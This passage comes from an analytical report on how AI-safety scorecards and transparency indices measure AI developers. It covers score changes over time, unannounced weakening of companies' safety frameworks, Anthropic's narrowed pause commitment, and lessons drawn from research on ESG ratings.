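Even if outsiders could tell whether an executive was lying, they would still have trouble predicting what the company would do. An executive might sincerely intend to delay a dangerous model, but investors could object, a rival's release could change the board's mind, or a successor could have different priorities.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sincere executive has a 70% chance of still being in charge when the decision arises, and then a 60% chance of prevailing over everyone who wants to release the model. The chance of a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. Suppose also that an insincere executive would never delay. A viewer who thinks the executive is 50% likely to be sincere should then expect a delay 21% of the time. Judging the executive sincere after watching an interview raises that to about 22%. Learning that the executive had firm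 legal authority to stop a release, and so would always prevail while in charge, would instead raise it from 21% to 35%.

An executive who cares little about safety may still keep a safety promise if breaking it would bring a large fine or drive away important customers. A change of leadership can improve a company's attitude to safety. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* noticed that Meta had begun to engage more with the risks of advanced AI after a leadership reshuffle.

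Interviewers could therefore learn more by asking about authority and past decisions than by asking whether an executive takes safety seriously. They could ask who can stop a release against the chief executive's wishes, when that last happened and how long the delay lasted. The institute found it unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of executive leadership. OpenAI's leadership can override its internal Safety Advisory Group. If an executive named a release that such a group had delayed, journalists and former employees could confirm or dispute the claim.

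## How scores and safety policies change over time

A grade describes the documents that were available when raters collected them. Companies may respond by publishing more, and they may also rewrite a policy that raters have already scored. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best source for studying how companies respond, because it has had three editions since October 2023 and six companies appear in all of them.

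### Why transparency scores rose in 2024

A company earns one point for each of the index's 100 indicators that its disclosures satisfy, such as stating how much energy it used to train its main model.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
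| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |
| Average of all companies in that edition | 37 | 58 | 41 |

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives lower 2025 totals for Anthropic and Meta in one passage than in its table, but only the table's totals fit its overall average.

A score can rise because a company behaves better, because it documents more, or because the raters change their method. In 2024 the researchers kept the same 100 indicators and the same standard for awarding a point, but instead of searching the web themselves, as they had in 2023, they asked each company to submit a report covering every indicator. This let companies point to documents that the researchers had missed. Changes in which companies took part explain little of the 21-point rise in the average score, since the eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average.

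Newly disclosed information explains most of the rise in the average score, from about 37 in 2023 to about 58 in 2024. Bommasani and colleagues found that companies released information they had never made public before on an average of 16.6 indicators. This added 14.2 points to the 2024 average, which would otherwise have been about 44. Some of the remaining 7 points probably came from documents that already existed in 2023.

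A developer's score can change a lot while the underlying facts stay the same. AI21 Labs' score rose from 25 to 75 between two assessments of the same model, Jurassic-2. The company had published its first model card for Jurassic-2 during the scoring, and had estimated the carbon emissions from building it at 200 to 300 tonnes. This information was useful to customers and researchers, but the emissions themselves had not changed, and the 50-point increase is not evidence that AI21 Labs had become more careful.

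Some developers earned points because they had nothing to disclose. The average score on data labour, which covers the pay and conditions of people who prepare training data, rose from 17% to 50%. Three of the 14 developers had reported that they used no outside workers for this. The other 11 averaged 36%.

Evidence that safety practices improved is harder to find. Companies mostly earned points that required little effort. Twelve of the 14 developers described their models' risks, but only four published tests for intentional harms such as disinformation. If scoring had pushed many companies to do new safety work, more of them should have had test results to report.

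### Why the scores fell in 2025

The average then dropped by 17 points, from 58 to 41. Much of the drop came from scoring different companies, though *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* treats it as a decline in transparency. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 6 points, from 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged 63 in 2024, and the four that replaced them, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 22.

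Even the 6-point fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers had made the test harder and 55 of its indicators were entirely new. Anthropic and Mistral also stopped filing their own reports, which tends to lower a score. IBM still rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72, while the other seven companies all fell, by an average of about 15 points.

Specific cases are better evidence of a real decline than the averages. AI21 Labs disclosed the size of its training data, its computing use and its carbon emissions in 2024, but disclosed none of these for its new model in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing power. Meta still disclosed the type of chips it had used but stopped disclosing the number, and it did not publish a technical report for Llama 4.

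Only some of these losses matter for safety. OpenAI no longer names its computing supplier, but this puts nobody in more danger. A change in how it describes its enforcement against misuse is more worrying. For GPT-4, OpenAI explained that human reviewers and automated classifiers looked for violations, and that repeat offenders faced warnings, suspensions or bans. It says far less about enforcement in the system card for its later model o3. OpenAI may still take all of these measures, but outsiders have less information to check.

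AI21 Labs' emissions estimate also shows that a company may keep up a disclosure only while it is interested in the scorecard. Fourteen of the 19 companies the researchers approached in 2024 filed reports, but only seven of 23 did in 2025. One company that declined said its team was too busy.

### Writing for the test

EleutherAI, an open-source research group, criticised the index soon after its first edition in 2023. It argued that the index measures how well a company documents a commercial product, and that publishing a single score encourages companies to optimise for it. A company could hire staff to write a page on each indicator without changing anything else it does. Small research groups could not afford this, so established companies would score higher. EleutherAI compared such documentation to a gun maker handing out pamphlets about firearm injuries, which may be good practice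 but does not make the company more transparent.

The critics' best example was GPT-4. OpenAI got half the points for describing the model and its training methods, although the critics said the company had disclosed nothing substantial about how it built GPT-4. Releasing a model's weights and training data would let outsiders check many claims, but it earned a developer only three points that it could not get in other ways.

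The critics were not neutral, because they had worked on BLOOM-Z, an open model covered by the index, or belonged to institutions that had. They gave it a score of 85, while the index had given it 53. But some of their corrections are easy to accept. For example, the index's researchers had recorded no owner for the computers used to train BLOOM-Z, although the model's research paper named one.

The index's researchers replied privately, and EleutherAI quoted two of their answers. The first was that releasing weights helps a developer earn points on six indicators. EleutherAI responded that GPT-4 had earned five of the six without releasing its weights. The second was that a developer could earn points on user data by stating that it does not store or sell any. EleutherAI thought it unreasonable to expect a research project to deny everything that someone might suspect.

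Later editions addressed several of these complaints. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledged that companies can game transparency and that the bar for a point had been low. In 2025 the researchers admitted that earlier editions had rewarded disclosures that were not useful, such as a statement that a language model can generate text. They also stopped penalising companies that cannot get their energy figures from a cloud provider, as long as those companies name the provider. Nathan Lambert, the first author of the critique, reviewed the new indicators.

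These changes reduce the reward for empty answers, but companies still earn points by writing things down. IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history, and almost all its disclosures follow the format of the examples the researchers sent out, so it was clearly writing for the test. IBM was also one of only two companies to disclose a model's cost with a breakdown, reporting about $10 million for Granite 3 8B. Writing for the test can therefore be useful when an indicator requires a specific fact, though it is much less useful when a general statement is enough.

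A scorecard for safety frameworks is easier to game than one for disclosed facts, because the raters are scoring intentions. A company can promise to appoint a risk officer before it has found one, whereas it has to calculate its training costs before it can state them. The improvements that Stelling and colleagues suggest help a company that only wants more points as much as they help a sincere one.

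G42 had more direct help, since SaferAI worked on its framework. G42 has published only one version, so outsiders cannot compare it with an earlier one to see what SaferAI's help changed. A score from an independent rater using different criteria would be a fairer test than SaferAI's own score.

Scoring sometimes leads companies to publish information that raters had wanted for years. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies in the White House study had published nothing about how they protect their model weights. In 2025, eight of the 13 companies in the transparency index described their protections, in some cases because the researchers had asked. The companies may have published these descriptions without changing their security.

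### What happens to promises after raters score them

Companies can also change a promise after raters have given them credit for it. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how often this happens and whether companies tell their readers. Zhu collected every retrievable public version of the safety frameworks of the twelve companies that SaferAI scored, along with each company's explanation of its changes. Seven of the twelve had revised their frameworks.

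Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that the company will do something, from a firm "must" to a weak "may". A change is material if it affects what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who must act, how firm it is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Rewording that changes none of these is not material.

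For each material change, the study then considers a reader who sees only the company's explanation. The change is announced if that reader would learn that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the company names the topic but not what happened to it, and silent if the company does not mention even the topic. This gives two rates:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

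lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained 69 commitments. In version 3.0, Anthropic left nine of them materially unchanged, strengthened four, and either weakened the other 56, removed them or moved them to another document. It also added 26 new commitments, for a total of 4 + 56 + 26 = 86 material changes. In its explanation of the revision, Anthropic announced 28 of these changes, partly announced 31 and left out 27. The lenient rate of unannounced changes is 27 / 86, or 31%. The strict rate, which also counts the partly announced changes, is (27 + 31) / 86, or 67%.

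One of the partly announced changes affected when Anthropic would run a full new assessment. A fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the scale of training, had been one trigger. Anthropic announced a new schedule for risk reports but did not mention that it had dropped this trigger. In one of the unannounced changes, Anthropic removed a promise to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards.

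| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
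| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 88 | 43 | 23 | 22 | no explanation | no explanation |

Eight of the revisions came with an explanation from the company. These explanations left out 30% of the changes completely (the lenient rate) and gave only the topic of another 34%, which makes the strict rate 64%.

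OpenAI had promised in its safety policy to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version kept only an optional clause on outside testing, and OpenAI did not mention this in its twelve-item list of changes. Google DeepMind had defined one danger threshold as AI progress speeding up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. It later removed both the "twice" and the dates, and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

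Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or moved the commitment. That share falls to 48% of all material changes if the 173 new commitments are included. Companies have loosened old promises while adding new ones, so the 75% does not show that frameworks as a whole have become weaker. Meta's revision, for example, added 57 commitments and weakened only 11. Whether the additions make up for the losses depends on their content, since a promise to publish a quarterly report does not replace a promise to stop training.

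Zhu also counted a change as weakening if it made a commitment stronger in one way and weaker in another. Without these mixed cases, the share of changes counted as weakening falls from 75% to 70%.

### Do companies hide the bad news?

Under the strict definition, companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions. Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, Diane Vaughan's term from her research on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster for how specialists each see only their own part of an organisation's work. The people who write a list of changes may miss many of them for this reason, but they should miss weakenings and strengthenings about equally. The other is Meyer and Rowan's decoupling, which would lead companies to advertise strengthenings and say less about weakenings.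 Zhu thinks the data fit decoupling better.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Under the lenient definition, companies did not mention the topic for 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings, a difference that could easily be chance. But they were less likely to say that a commitment had become weaker than that one had become stronger. Microsoft, for instance, described moving its regular review from every six months to every twelve as "adjusting" the schedule. Such wording could be deliberate, or it could be ordinary corporate politeness.

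The study's main weakness is that only Zhu coded the changes by hand. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped with the first round of coding, and further runs and versions of Claude did all the reliability checks. Zhu also wrote the rules, settled the disputed cases and had a hypothesis about the result. Agreement among copies of one company's model may reflect only their shared tendencies. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study.

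The checks did help show which results to trust. Two other versions of Claude agreed almost perfectly with the final coding on whether a change was material (alphas of 0.94 and 1.00). They agreed much less on whether the company had announced it (alphas of 0.59 and 0.60, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions). The lenient rate is especially sensitive to these judgments. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%.

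Most material changes are therefore very likely hard to identify from companies' explanations. The share that companies leave out altogether is much less certain. Zhu also made no comparison with other industries, so 64% may be normal for corporate policies.

Marked-up copies, which show every edit, would solve much of the problem. Anthropic publishes them for most of its revisions, but did not for version 3.0, its largest revision. Zhu traced five material changes in the next revision, from 3.0 to 3.1. The marked-up copy showed all five, but Anthropic's written summaries omitted two. Neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice requires companies to list each change. California requires a justification within 30 days, but a company can write one without mentioning most of its changes.

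SB 53 might encourage weaker promises, because a company risks a fine for violating its own framework. There is no sign of this so far. Before the law took effect in January 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 72% afterwards. There were so few revisions in each period that the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known weakened promise is Anthropic's. Its original policy defined AI Safety Levels, which matched levels of dangerous ability with required safeguards. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The wording changed in several steps, which can be followed in the passages that Zhu reproduces:

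| Version | What Anthropic said it would do |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | "Pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outstripped its ability to follow the safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | If it could not provide the required safeguards immediately, act promptly to reduce the risk in the meantime, with substitute measures allowed if they gave the same level of assurance |
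| 2.2, May 2025 | Pause training if a new model matched or exceeded one that needed stricter security, until that security was in place |
| 3.0, February 2026 | If it had a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor would soon have one, delay as needed to contain catastrophic risk, for as long as it believed it had a significant lead |

Under the 2023 wording, outsiders could in principle tell whether Anthropic had broken its promise by comparing a model's abilities with the company's safeguards. The 2026 promise is narrower, and it is harder to check because outsiders would also need to know how close rivals were and whether Anthropic believed it had a significant lead. Rivals' unreleased models are secret, and so are the discussions in which Anthropic's managers would form that belief.

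Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also adds recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside review of those reports. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says the revision is meant to reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Outsiders could learn more about current models from risk reports than from a promise about future ones, but the reports do not commit the company to stopping if the findings are bad.

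*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's main argument for dropping the old pledge. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world could become less safe. Anthropic had also hoped the industry would reach a consensus on the risks, but it had not. According to Firstpost, Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

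Anthropic's argument is reasonable, but whether it holds depends on how far a pause would set the company back. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful company leads and 20% if a careless one does, and that each is equally likely to lead. The overall risk is then 15%. If pausing halved the careful company's risk to 5% but gave the careless company a 90% chance of leading, the overall risk would rise to 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 20% = 18.5%, and the pause would do harm. If pausing gave the careless company only a 60% chance of leading, the overall risk would fall to 14%, and the pause would be worthwhile. The argument therefore supports an exception for cases where Anthropic would lose the lead by pausing, but it is a weaker reason to forgo a short pause that rivals could not exploit.

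The writer Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that AI companies' safety commitments are worthless, and many now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

A safety promise that a company later withdraws can still affect its behaviour in the meantime, and withdrawing it in public invites the kind of criticism that Anthropic received. But as critics point out, a commitment to pause matters most when pausing would put a company behind its competitors, and Anthropic cited competition as a reason for dropping its 2023 pledge. Raters who treated that pledge as evidence of what Anthropic would do under pressure now have good reason to give such pledges less weight, whichever company makes them.

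Withdrawing a promise that the company no longer intends to keep also has some merit, because it makes the company's documents more accurate and may not change its conduct. A scorecard for frameworks would still lower the company's score, and would give a better one to a rival that left an equally unrealistic promise in place.

Anthropic's overall score in the *AI Safety Index* fell by only 0.01 between the editions before and after it gave up its best-known safety promise. The company's refusal of the Pentagon's demands may have made up for the weaker pledge, or reviewers may have given it credit for its new risk reports. Someone who followed only the overall grade would not have learned that the promise was gone.

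### Promises that depend on rivals

Other companies have made similar changes. OpenAI's second framework allows it to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI listed this change openly. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose when it decides on a release.

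Meta's case is less clear. The instruction for high-risk models was "Do not release" in its first framework and is "Deploy with mitigations" in the second. Meta announced the change, and Zhu counts it as a weakening. But the old version also called for staff to reduce the risk to moderate levels, and the new one requires strong evidence that safeguards can withstand attack before a high-risk model is released. A company might be safer if it followed the new rule strictly than if it followed the old one loosely.

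Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring a model's risk relative to competitors' models could weaken standards across the industry. If one careless company releases a dangerous model, OpenAI may relax its safeguards. Google DeepMind may then decide that its own model adds little extra risk, and Anthropic may decide that it no longer has a lead to protect. Each company could do this while fully complying with its own framework, so a rater checking for broken promises would find none.

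If a developer's safety promise depends on what its competitors do, a rater who scores each framework separately can easily miss that condition. To judge such a promise, outsiders need to know how the least careful competitor is likely to behave, and that competitor may not have published a framework.

### When a grade expires

SaferAI's 34% score for Anthropic is for version 2.2 of the company's policy, so readers can now learn very little from it about the current version. By July 2026, six of the twelve companies in the study (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI) had replaced the frameworks that SaferAI scored.

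A scorecard can be out of date within weeks. The Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence for its latest index on June 3, 2026. xAI issued a new framework on June 30, and the changelog in the latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is dated July 8.

Version numbers are only a rough guide to how much a policy has changed. Anthropic's version 3.1 left 56 of the 60 commitments in version 3.0 materially unchanged, so a careful score for version 3.0 would have remained nearly right. Meta replaced its framework in March 2025 but kept the version number, 1.1. The new text no longer covered models that merely match the most advanced ones, so two raters scoring "version 1.1" could have read different commitments.

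Zhu recommends that raters state which version of a policy they scored and score the policy again after each revision. Keeping a copy of the text would also help, since companies sometimes withdraw old versions. Until raters do this routinely, anyone using a grade should compare its date with that of the company's current policy, because the grade no longer applies if the company has since rewritten its commitments.

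## What ratings of corporate responsibility show

Scorecards for AI companies are only a few years old, but investors have used similar ratings of ordinary companies since the 1980s. An ESG rating is a commercial score of a company's environmental, social and governance conduct, including its pollution, working conditions and board. Like AI raters, ESG raters rely heavily on what companies choose to disclose. But they cover thousands of companies, some of which also appear in official records of pollution and fines, so researchers can test ESG ratings in ways that are not yet possible for AI scorecards.

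### How much ESG raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. Correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. If the scores follow a bell curve, two raters with a correlation of 0.54 will put two randomly chosen companies in the same order about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement, was 0.55 for all six raters together, below the usual minimum of 0.667.

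Credit raters agree far more closely than ESG raters do. Berg and colleagues put the correlation between credit raters' ratings at 0.99, which would mean that two raters rank a pair of companies in the same order about 95% of the time. *Peer Groups Matter* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* comparison that found somewhat less agreement among credit raters. In that comparison, R² (the share of variation in one rating that another accounts for) was 13% for ESG ratings and 82% for credit ratings, equivalent to correlations of about 0.36 and 0.91.

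Credit raters have an easier job than ESG raters. They estimate the chance that a company will fail to pay its debts, which is a clear event, and they work from accounts that follow mature standards. ESG raters first have to decide what counts as responsible conduct, and companies have wide discretion over what they report. Raters of AI safety face much the same problems as ESG raters.

| What the raters scored | Average correlation |
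|---|---|
| Environment | 0.53 |
| Social conduct | 0.42 |
| Governance | 0.30 |
| Environmental policy | 0.55 |
| Energy | 0.38 |
| Water | 0.36 |
| Membership of the UN Global Compact (one pair of raters) | 0.92 |
| Separate chief executive and board chair (one pair of raters) | 0.59 |

Raters disagreed even about some plain facts. Anyone can look up whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet the scores of the two raters that recorded this had a correlation of only 0.59. The raters may have used information from different dates or different definitions. On lobbying, one pair of raters' scores were negatively correlated, so companies that scored well with one tended to score badly with the other. The low agreement on governance is a bad sign for ratings of AI developers, which also require judging from outside who holds power in a company.

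### Where the disagreement comes from

Two ESG ratings can differ in scope (which subjects they cover), in measurement (how they score the same subject) and in weight (how much each subject counts). As an example of a difference in measurement, suppose that raters A and B both score one company's labour practices. A uses staff turnover, which is low, and B uses the number of lawsuits from workers, which is high, so A gives the company a higher score.

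| Subject | A's score | A's weight | B's score | B's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour practices | +2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Pollution | −1 | 0.3 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Lobbying | +2 | 0.2 | not covered | none |
| Overall | +1.1 | | −1.0 | |

The gap between the overall scores is 2.1, which divides as follows:

- Scope contributes 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, because only A covers lobbying.
- To isolate measurement, give both raters the same weights on the subjects they share, here the average of their own (0.5 for labour practices and 0.4 for pollution). Their different scores for labour practices then contribute 0.5 × 3 = 1.5.
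- Weight accounts for the remaining 0.2, because B gives more importance to pollution, where the company does badly.

Berg and colleagues did a similar calculation for every pair of raters, after sorting the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories. Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%. Under a second method, scope mattered as much as measurement, but weight still mattered little.

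ESG raters would therefore gain little by agreeing on weights alone. The shares may differ for AI scorecards, whose raters use very different kinds of evidence. For example, Google DeepMind's position relative to Meta depends largely on whether a scorecard counts safety research, which is a matter of scope.

Averaging several ratings helps more. If *k* raters have a typical correlation of *r* with each other, the reliability of their average is

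kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

For six raters and a correlation of 0.54 between them, the Spearman-Brown formula gives their average rating a reliability of 3.24 / 3.70 = 0.88. An investor who averaged all six ratings would get a fairly stable ranking, but averaging would not remove any mistake that the raters share.

### The rater effect

A rater who scores a company well in one category tends to score it well in others. Berg and colleagues call this the rater effect. They measured it by testing how much of the variation in category scores different information could explain.

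| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Which company it is | 22% |
| The company, and which rater is scoring it | 38% |
| The company, and which category it is | 47% |
| All of these | 62% |

The company being rated explains 22 percent of the variation in ratings, and the rater explains another 15 or 16 percentage points. One possible reason is that analysts specialise in particular companies, so an analyst who admires a company's environmental record may also rate its labour practices more favourably.

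A conversation with S&P Global, one of the six raters, suggested another possible reason. Some raters will not give a company a good score on an indicator, however well it performs, unless it has answered the matching survey question. A company that ignores the survey would then get low scores in many categories without any analyst being biased against it. The study could not establish how much each explanation contributes.

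Organizations that rate AI developers can limit the rater effect by assigning different subjects to different scorers, as SaferAI did when it gave governance to a separate scorer. Reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* who grade the same company in several domains are more prone to the effect.

### Why more disclosure can bring more disagreement

Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2019), in *Why is Corporate Virtue in the Eye of The Beholder?*, found that the more a company disclosed, the more its environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings differed. They used ratings of 5,637 companies by three large raters between 2004 and 2016, along with a separate score for how much each company disclosed. The opposite is true in finance, where analysts agree more on profit forecasts, and agencies on credit ratings, when companies are more open.

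Disclosure probably caused at least some of this disagreement. The pattern also appeared within the same companies over time. When a country or stock exchange made ESG disclosure compulsory, disagreement about the affected companies tended to rise relative to others. Those companies had not chosen the timing, so the result is hard to attribute to differences between companies that volunteer information and those that do not.

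Raters can agree about a company that discloses little because they make similar assumptions about what is missing. If a company does not report workplace injuries, raters are likely to assume the worst when most of its competitors report them, and to assume the company is average when hardly any do. Once the company publishes an injury rate, each rater has to decide whether it is good. One might compare it with the industry average and another with the company's rate the year before, and they could reach opposite conclusions.

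The same could happen with AI companies. Raters who all give a failing grade to a company that discloses nothing may agree only because they treat missing disclosure the same way. If companies start to publish detailed risk reports, their grades may differ more between scorecards, even though the raters know more.

Christensen and colleagues also found that raters disagreed most about the companies with the lowest average ratings, then about those with the highest, and least about those in the middle. This is a problem for investors, who mostly want to identify the best and worst companies. The pattern may not hold for the lowest-rated AI companies, because several of them have published very little for raters to disagree about.

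The published version, *Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?*, adds that raters disagree more about outcomes than about policies. A rater can check fairly easily whether a company has a policy on corruption, but needs more judgment to decide whether its record is acceptable. A scorecard that mostly counts policies should therefore be more reliable, but it is valid only if companies with better policies also behave better.

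### Testing ratings against pollution and fines

*How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (Chatterji, Levine and Toffel, 2007) compared environmental ratings from KLD, one of the oldest ESG raters, with official records for 588 large US companies between 1991 and 2003. KLD recorded seven possible strengths, such as recycling and clean energy, and seven possible concerns, such as hazardous waste and regulatory problems.

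The concerns predicted later harm, but the strengths did not. The table compares a company that had one more concern with otherwise similar companies, using records that became public about two years after the rating.

| Outcome | Sample average | With one more concern | The same, after allowing for the company's past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | | nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
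| Value of penalties | $2,040 | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties per year | 1.06 | 1.23 | 1.15 |
| Chance of a major spill | 14.0% | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The last column matters because heavy polluters tend to remain heavy polluters, so a rater could predict a lot by copying last year's figures. KLD's concerns still added some information beyond those figures. An extra strength had no large or statistically significant link with any of the outcomes.

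Companies with more strengths also tended to have slightly more concerns, possibly because companies in dirty industries have more environmental programmes to advertise. Many academic studies had subtracted concerns from strengths to get a single score. That score did predict pollution, but its predictive power came from the concerns. A single grade for an AI company could have the same problem if it combines recorded failures, which may predict conduct, with points for policies that don't predict it.

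These results fit signalling theory's prediction that public evidence identifies the worst companies better than the best. But they cover only environmental ratings from one rater. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity* found that KLD's ratings of diversity and governance predicted later performance in both areas. Some facts in those areas, such as the number of women on a board, may be easier for outsiders to observe.

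Chatterji and colleagues also found that KLD had not given the relevant concern to many of the companies with the worst 3% of records.

| Worst 3% by | Companies | Share with the relevant concern |
|---|---|---|
| Total emissions | 31 | 81% |
| Emissions per dollar of sales | 32 | 53% |
| Total penalties | 31 | 68% |
| Penalties per dollar of sales | 35 | 49% |

KLD was better at identifying the companies that did the most damage in total than those that did the most damage relative to their size. That may have been deliberate, since total damage is what affects the public, but it made a small company with poor practices more likely to escape notice. Size could either raise or lower an AI developer's rating. Large companies publish more documents for raters to credit, but they probably also attract more journalists and lawsuits.

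### Real improvement and better paperwork

A bad rating can lead a company to improve. In *How firms respond to being rated*, Chatterji and Toffel (2010) expected the strongest response from poorly rated companies, especially those that could improve cheaply. According to Chicago Booth Review's *One Way to Tame Polluters* (2015), they found that companies with poor environmental ratings tended to reduce their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none. Some of this reduction may have happened without the ratings, because a company rated after an unusually bad year is likely to do better the next.

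Cornaggia and Cornaggia (2024), in *ESG Ratings Management*, found a less encouraging response in monthly ratings from Sustainalytics, another leading rater, from 2009 to 2019. When Sustainalytics gave a criterion more weight, companies' scores on it rose in the same month. A one-percentage-point increase in weight went with a rise equal to about 14% of a typical change in score.

The effect was strongest for criteria on preparedness, many of which require only a written policy on a subject such as data privacy or money laundering. A company can write such a policy within a month, but it can hardly clean up its factories that quickly. The effect was also stronger at companies that had more to gain from a good rating because they had more ESG-focused investors.

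Cornaggia and Cornaggia tested several explanations for the higher scores. They found little or no sign that the extra points predicted fewer damaging news stories or lower toxic emissions, as they should have if companies had improved. Sustainalytics might instead have changed how it scored a criterion when it changed the weight, which could explain why scores became more volatile but not why they went up.

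The most likely explanation is that companies influenced their scores. Sustainalytics sends each company a draft report and asks for comments and more information before it finishes the rating. The researchers did not observe those exchanges, so their evidence of influence is indirect. AI raters who invite companies to reply face the same difficulty, because a reply may correct a mistake or just add a convenient document.

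Companies' responses to ratings probably depend on what raters count. A company may have to pollute less to remove a concern about emissions, but it may need only a new policy to get credit for preparedness. According to an article on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, ESG measurement has historically emphasised activities over outcomes. Raters of AI developers face an awkward choice between scoring policies and scoring outcomes, because policies are easier to score consistently but also easier to produce for show.

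### Raters who change old scores

Investors pay for most ESG ratings, which gives raters an incentive to show that companies with high scores earn better returns. *Is History Repeating Itself?* (Berg, Fabisik and Sautner, 2021) found that the data company Refinitiv had changed its historical scores in a way that made this link appear.

One study compared two copies of Refinitiv's corporate responsibility scores for 2011 to 2017, downloaded in September 2018 and September 2020. Between those dates, Refinitiv announced a new scoring method and applied it to past years as well. The median overall score was 18% lower in the newer copy, and the median environmental score was 44% lower. Only 70% of the scores in the top tenth of one copy were also in the top tenth of the other.

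Companies with higher environmental and social scores did not later earn higher stock returns in the original data, but in the rewritten data, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with returns 0.94 percentage points higher per year. An investor testing a strategy on the rewritten data would have seen a profit that nobody could have earned using the scores available at the time.

The researchers argue that Refinitiv's commercial incentives plausibly explain the changes. This is hard to prove, because the new method could have produced the same pattern by accident. One known change is that companies that did not report on certain subjects now received a score of zero for them instead of 0.5. If those companies also happened to have lower returns, this change alone could have created some of the link between scores and returns.

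Refinitiv also kept changing past scores without announcing it. The researchers downloaded the scores for the same years twice in early 2021, six weeks apart, and found that 86% had changed, although the underlying data had changed for only 6% of companies. In 2020, Refinitiv had told its users that it would not alter scores more than three years old. It has since offered a separate subscription to the scores as they stood at each date.

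The link between ESG scores and stock returns is doubtful. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that the scores contain some useful information, especially about returns, even though raters disagree. Alves, Krueger and van Dijk (2025) found very little evidence that scores from seven raters were related to the returns of more than 16,000 stocks in 48 countries between 2001 and 2020. Neither result settles whether the ratings measure responsibility, because a careful company can still be a poor investment.

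Business ties may also affect ratings. Tang, Yan and Yao found that companies received higher ESG ratings if they shared major shareholders with the rater, according to Cornaggia and Cornaggia. Institutional Shareholder Services, another rater, also sells companies advice on their ESG performance. SaferAI had a similar conflict when it scored G42's safety framework after helping to write it.

### How far the comparison holds for AI companies

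People who rate AI developers work under most of the conditions that make ESG ratings unreliable. ESG research is therefore some reason to give more weight to a documented failure, such as releasing a model without the promised safety report, than to a written policy. But AI companies differ in several ways from the companies in these studies.

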